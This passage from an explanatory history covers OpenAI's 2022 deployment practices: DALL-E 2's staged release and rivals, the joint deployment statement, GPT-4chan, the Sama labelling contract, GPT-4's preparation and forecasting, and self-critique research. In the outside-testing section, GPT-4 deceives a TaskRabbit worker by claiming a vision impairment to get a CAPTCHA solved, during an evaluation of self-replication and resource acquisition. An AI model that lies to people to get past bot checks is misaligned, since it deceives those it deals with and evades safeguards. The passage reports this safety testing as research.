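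The first 400 users were also unusual, because most were OpenAI's staff or their friends and had good reason to follow the rules. The policy banned even images of ballot boxes, so some of the 15 violations may have harmed no one. The figures are reasonable evidence that obvious abuse was not widespread during the preview, but they were a poor guide to how a million people with no ties to OpenAI would behave.

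### Whether the preview sped up the competition

Vox thought OpenAI should have held back, because a preview would spur others to release their own systems faster. OpenAI had acknowledged much the same risk in its Risks and Limitations document. Brundage had said that OpenAI released the preview partly to learn from its use and partly because rivals were catching up. Vox objected to the second motive because if every company assumes its rivals will go ahead anyway, none has a reason to wait. It wanted to change these incentives, and relayed proposals from Anthropic, another AI company, to give academics more computing power and to turn good voluntary practices into law. Others in the field complained instead that OpenAI was admitting far too few people.

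The rivals that appeared in 2022 mostly support one of Brundage's claims, that competitors were already close behind. Google's Imagen came about seven weeks after DALL-E 2, and a commenter under Swimmer963's post judged it "convincingly better". Seven weeks is very little time to conceive, train and write up such a system, so Google had almost certainly begun earlier. Google also didn't release Imagen to the public, at least at first, so DALL-E 2 had not pushed it into a hasty release.

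Boris Dayma, an independent researcher in Houston, built Craiyon, a simpler image generator, from OpenAI's paper on the first DALL-E and released it before DALL-E 2 was announced. It spread across the internet in June under the name DALL-E mini. People who could not get into DALL-E 2 used it instead, as TechRadar's *DALL-E enters beta and will invite a million new users* noted. The preview had advertised a kind of tool that almost nobody could use, and some of the demand went to a cruder one, which was not quite the effect Vox feared. Screenshot's *AI art generator DALL·E mini is spewing awfully racist images* (2022) reported on the racist images that people got from it.

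Midjourney, a small independent company, opened its image generator to the public in July, the same month as OpenAI's beta. The timing alone does not establish whether DALL-E 2 led Midjourney to open sooner.

Stable Diffusion mattered most. Stability AI released it with open weights in August 2022, so anyone could download the model and run it on a home computer with a recent graphics card. Users could also switch off its filter against sexual images. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared the two systems in *Video Deepfake Abuse*. DALL-E 2's safeguards let some explicit images through, but the researchers found no evidence that anyone had used it to make sexual images of particular people on a large scale. Communities formed within months to make such images with Stable Diffusion. DreamBooth, a technique released in September 2022, could teach the model a person's appearance from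 three to five photographs, which could come from social media.

This comparison suggests that OpenAI's controls worked well but could not protect the public. OpenAI used what it learned from its testers to improve DALL-E 2's filters, but this did nothing to restrain a model that anyone could download. During the argument over faces, a forum user had predicted that competitors would undercut the whole "responsible AI" movement.

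The research behind Stable Diffusion dates from 2021, so its method did not depend on DALL-E 2. The excitement over the preview in April may still have brought in money for Stable Diffusion or sped up its release, but there is no way to test this. Stable Diffusion probably also put pressure on OpenAI, which abolished its waitlist in September, a month after Stable Diffusion came out, and gave up ownership of users' images in November. OpenAI credited better safety systems for both steps. Grimm suspected that Stable Diffusion had forced the change in ownership, but called this pure speculation.

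### Which rules OpenAI has kept

OpenAI still uses staged access for its riskier products. It launched Sora 2, its video generator, by limited invitation in September 2025, according to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). It also reintroduced rules on depicting real people. At launch, OpenAI restricted uploads of images of photorealistic people, refused text prompts for videos of public figures, and blocked videos of other real people who hadn't agreed to the use of their likeness.

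OpenAI has relaxed its policy more for still images. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes examining an uploaded image and the request together to detect malicious edits. It lists "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" among the things the company guards against, which is narrower than the 2022 ban on any likeness of a public figure.

OpenAI has also dropped the blanket ban on politics. For Sora 2, it tested its filters against "violative political persuasion" and separately tested them on harmless political material, which they allowed 98.67% of the time. Neither card has a general category for health. OpenAI still restricts sexual and violent images and can suspend accounts for repeated misuse. Sora users now get notice of a penalty and a chance to respond.

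OpenAI has replaced the corner watermark on still images with less visible labels. It attaches C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of a file's origin, and since ChatGPT Images 2.5 it has also embedded SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. Videos downloaded from Sora carry a visible mark that moves around the picture, which makes it harder to crop out than one in a corner.

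OpenAI also publishes some of the numbers that were missing in May 2022. To test ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and had an automated grader judge every result, including those that its filters had passed. In the standard mode, the filters missed 27 of the 685 violations that the grader found, or 3.9%. In the slower "thinking" mode, which produced far fewer forbidden images, they missed 58 of 464, or 12.5%. With version 2.5, 1.09% of such prompts led to a forbidden picture that the user would have seen, compared with 1.64% for version 2.0, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI gave no figure in either image card for how often the filters refuse harmless requests. It did report that Sora 2's filters wrongly blocked 3% of harmless material in the violence test and 5.4% in the self-harm test.

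## Language models: the joint statement and the preparation of GPT-4

OpenAI barred DALL-E 2's testers from commercial use, but it already had paying customers for its language models, as did its competitors. On June 2, 2022, OpenAI and two of those competitors, Cohere of Toronto and AI21 Labs of Tel Aviv, published joint recommendations for deploying language models. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) gives the full text, about a page under three headings: prohibit misuse, mitigate unintentional harm, and collaborate thoughtfully with stakeholders. The companies drew on their experience of selling access through APIs, but hoped the advice would also be useful to developers who released models openly. They called the recommendations preliminary and expected to change them a good deal.

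### What the statement asked of a provider

To prohibit misuse, a provider should publish rules against material harm such as spam, fraud and astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign). The rules should name fields that need extra scrutiny and ban high-risk uses such as classifying people by protected characteristics. Anyone can check for such rules in the provider's terms of use. The provider should enforce them with measures such as rate limits, content filters, approval of applications before launch, and monitoring for unusual activity. Outsiders can confirm that the rate limits and approval process exist, because customers run into them, but can't tell how much misuse the monitoring catches.

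An outsider checking for safeguards may also count measures that do very little. OpenAI had capped the length of GPT-3's output, partly to hinder people from writing long misleading articles. In March 2022 it reported that, judging by a pilot study, such limits had little effect on violations. It also said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year, but the three companies did not include such statistics among their recommendations in June.

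To limit unintentional harm, a provider should evaluate its models comprehensively, minimise sources of bias in the training text, and reduce unsafe behaviour, for example through learning from human feedback. In this technique, people rate a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. The provider should also document weaknesses, such as bias or a tendency to write insecure code. Outsiders can read the documentation and, if they have access to the model, look for weaknesses the provider left out.

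Outsiders cannot check the training text unless the provider shows it to them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) did not disclose how the dataset was built, the model's size or the training method, citing competition and safety. There was also no agreed meaning for "comprehensive" evaluation. OpenAI had complained in March 2022 that existing benchmarks often failed to reflect the misuse it saw in practice.

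The third heading covered people. A provider should build teams with diverse backgrounds, seek wide input, publish what it learns about safety and misuse, and treat everyone who works on the models with respect, including the contractors who label text. Outsiders can't tell which lessons a company has kept back, and they can see even less of its contractors' working conditions.

### Authors, supporters and critics

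Only Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs signed the document that OpenAI issued. Five others sent statements of support: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, John Bansemer of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and Percy Liang, who directed Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Anthropic called the practices an important step, and Google called them a thoughtful step "taken by these AI providers". None of the five promised to follow the recommendations.

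VentureBeat thought the endorsements might point to an emerging consensus, but objected that the recommendations were "rather abstract" and that nobody could enforce them, even against the companies that had signed. It expected the recommendations under the third heading to be the hardest to follow, citing the dismissal of the former heads of Google's AI ethics team. It also suggested that the companies might be preparing early for the European Union's AI Act, whose effects it expected around 2025.

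The criticism that the statement is too abstract is only partly fair. A ban on classifying people by protected characteristics is specific enough that anyone could tell whether a provider had one, but "comprehensive model evaluation" doesn't commit a company to any particular test or score. The criticism about enforcement applies to the whole document, because the companies set no deadline or penalty and appointed no auditor.

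Since August 2025, the AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation, except for some open-source models. Companies with the most capable models must also test them adversarially, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to regulators.

Liang commended the three companies but noted that they had written the principles from the perspective of model developers. He wanted academics, civil society and more of industry to help write detailed norms, because it was "not just the end result but the legitimacy of the process that matters". This complaint would be fair even if every recommendation were sound, because companies that write their own rules also choose which questions to leave out. These three offered no advice on when a provider should not release a model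 at all.

### GPT-4chan

The same month, academics condemned a language model called GPT-4chan. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, had trained it on more than three million threads from a 4chan message board full of racist and sexist posts. He then used it to post more than 30,000 messages on 4chan without revealing that a bot had written them, and called the project a prank. Liang and Rob Reich, also of Stanford, wrote a public condemnation that 360 people had signed by July 5. The signers included Miles Brundage of OpenAI and Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere.

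Kilcher's conduct clearly violated the joint statement's standards. Mass posting under false pretences is close to spam and astroturfing, and Kilcher had sought out biased text instead of minimising it. But the statement's enforcement tools, such as application approval and rate limits, work only if a provider controls users' access to the model. Kilcher trained, ran and used the model, so nobody could reject the application or close the account. Public disapproval was the only remaining check, and Liang and Reich admitted that the field still lacked shared norms for responsible deployment.

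They also acknowledged that someone might reasonably train a model on toxic text so that the model can detect such text. OpenAI had been building a detector like this and needed people to read and label the text for it.

### The labour clause and the Sama contract

Perrigo (2023) reported in the TIME article *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a contractor with workers in Kenya. Many described sexual abuse, hate speech or violence. About three dozen people labelled the passages between November 2021 and March 2022. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour.

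Three workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama put the number at 70 and gave a higher range of pay, from $1.46 to $3.74 an hour. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally, and that counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that therapists were available at any time for individual or group sessions.

In February 2022 Sama began a second project for OpenAI, collecting violent and sexual images. It delivered 1,400, some of which were classed as child sexual abuse in a billing document. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them, and blamed a miscommunication. Within weeks Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI. Sama cited the image project, but employees told Perrigo that managers had also blamed bad press over its work for Facebook.

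Sama delivered its last batch in March, before OpenAI signed the statement, so OpenAI did not break it. But the contract is a good test of the clause on labour, because the three companies had given one concrete example of a proper standard, which was that labellers should be able to opt out of a task. OpenAI told Perrigo that its "previous understanding" was that Sama's workers could do so without penalty, and that Sama was responsible for pay and counselling. Meeting the clause takes more than that, since a provider can't hold a contractor to a standard without checking what it does. Perrigo had to rely on payslips, internal documents and anonymous interviews, which few outsiders could obtain.

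OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model in March 2023, states that every annotator could opt out of unpleasant tasks and received a market wage, and that the company had introduced wellness surveys for contractors' workers. These are the right commitments, but OpenAI named no contractor and published no survey results, so readers could not check these claims.

### What OpenAI was doing on GPT-4 in the spring of 2022

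OpenAI did not mention GPT-4 in the joint statement, though it was probably training the model at the time. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to its system card. In the launch post, *GPT-4*, OpenAI wrote that it had spent two years rebuilding its training software and had designed a supercomputer with Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. It had trained GPT-3.5 as a first "test run" of the system "a year ago", which would be about March 2022. By OpenAI's account, it fixed the bugs it found, and GPT-4's training then went unusually smoothly.

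OpenAI has not said when GPT-4's training began. LifeArchitect, a website that tracks language models, gives May 2022 on its page *GPT-4*, while other outside estimates say February. May fits OpenAI's account better if the company fixed the bugs before it began the larger run, but the "a year ago" in that account may be approximate. On either estimate, GPT-4 was in training on June 2.

OpenAI must therefore also have done most of the data preparation by then. As with DALL-E 2, it filtered the data before training, using classifiers and word lists to find and remove documents likely to contain inappropriate erotic text.

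In mid-2022 Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates challenged OpenAI to train an AI to pass an Advanced Placement biology exam without training it on the specific questions, as he recalled in an essay reprinted by SHRM as *The Age of AI has Begun*. The exam is a college-level test for American high-school students, and Gates expected the challenge to take two or three years. Within months, a GPT model got 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions right and did very well on the written ones, which an outside expert graded, according to GeekWire's *Bill Gates calls recent AI breakthroughs the biggest tech advance*. The demonstration took place in September according to Gates's essay, but in August according to Business Insider.

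The speed is less surprising if OpenAI was already training GPT-4 when Gates set the challenge. OpenAI may not have needed GPT-4 to pass. In tests it published later, GPT-3.5 scored 4 out of 5 on the biology exam, where 3 usually counts as a pass, and GPT-4 scored 5. OpenAI did no special training for these exams. Some questions were in the training data, so it also scored the model without them and reported the lower of the two scores.

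### The first outside testing

OpenAI began recruiting outside testers in August 2022 and released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. That left about seven months for outside testing, compared with nine weeks at most for DALL-E 2. More than 50 experts took part, from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, law and education. OpenAI acknowledged that these experts typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its choice of testers probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already worried about.

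The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources on its own. The center connected GPT-4 to a program that let the model run code and delegate work to copies of itself. In one task, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

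The Center found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself. But it had tested early versions and could not fine-tune them (train them further) for the task. The released version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, so the result did not fully apply to it.

OpenAI also asked skilled forecasters how the launch of GPT-4 might affect competition between developers, a concern Vox had raised about DALL-E 2. They predicted that quieter publicity and a further six months' delay would each reduce the pressure to race, but OpenAI went ahead without the extra delay.

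### Forecasting GPT-4 from small models

A training run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so OpenAI used small runs to predict how the large one should turn out. It predicted the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower is better. The scaling law it fitted was

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computation used in training, on a scale where GPT-4's run equals 1, and L(C) is the resulting loss. The constant c is the loss that no amount of computation can remove, because text is never perfectly predictable. The avoidable part, aC^b, equals a for GPT-4 and shrinks as computation grows, at a rate set by the negative exponent b.

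With the invented values a = 0.2, b = –0.1 and c = 1.0, a model with C = 0.0001 has a loss of 0.2 × 2.51 + 1.0, or 1.50. At C = 0.001 the loss is 1.40, and at C = 1 it is 1.20. Each tenfold increase in computation removes about a fifth of the avoidable part of the loss. A plain power law, which leaves out c, would give about 1.08 for GPT-4 instead of 1.20 if it were fitted to the invented losses at C = 0.00001 and C = 0.0001.

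OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss by fitting a curve to the results of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from that run. It measured the loss on its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI reported that the forecast was highly accurate and showed the match on a graph, but gave no figure for the error.

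A loss of 1.20 tells nobody whether a model can write a working program. OpenAI therefore also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, this time from models with up to a thousandth of the computation. It used a similar curve:

–E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(–k)

The left side is the average, over a group of problems, of minus the logarithm of the pass rate. It falls towards zero as the pass rate approaches 100%. The method does not work for problems that small models almost never solve, because their pass rate is then too low to estimate. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It recorded its forecasts before training ended. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were nearly as good. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group, and OpenAI did not explain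 why.

Some abilities did not follow a smooth curve. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did much better, so extending the trend would have given the wrong prediction. OpenAI argued that forecasting abilities before training would help with decisions about safety. It published no such forecast for the dangerous abilities its outside testers looked for, and they had to examine the model itself.

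### Models that criticise their own summaries

Learning from human feedback works only if people notice when an answer is bad, which gets harder as models improve. In June 2022, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a model could help people spot bad answers. They trained language models both to summarise some aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to point out flaws in such summaries.

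They then asked people to find as many flaws as they could in a set of summaries. Some were written by the model, some by people trying to write good summaries, and some by people who had deliberately planted a subtle flaw. Half of the reviewers worked alone. The others saw up to eight critiques by the model, which they could use, edit or ignore.

Reviewers with help found about 50% more flaws. These reviewers might have accepted bad critiques, so Saunders and colleagues asked the writers of the misleading summaries to check the results. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The share of valid critiques hardly changed, at 71% with help and 73% without.

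Larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. This matters for supervising stronger models, because the model that helps people check a system might improve along with it. But when asked for a yes-or-no verdict on whether a summary was flawed, the models seemed to detect flaws that they left out of their written critiques, and this gap did not clearly shrink with size. The researchers eventually wanted to use the method on work that people can't easily check, such as complex code, but had so far tested it only on a task that people could check by reading the text.

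By March 2023 OpenAI was using GPT-4 to help people evaluate AI outputs. It also had GPT-4 check its own answers for invented claims. The model listed any it found, rewrote the answer without them and checked again, up to five times. OpenAI then used pairs of original and corrected answers to train the model that scored GPT-4's responses. Because GPT-4 did the checking, any invented claim it missed could enter the training data as part of a corrected answer.
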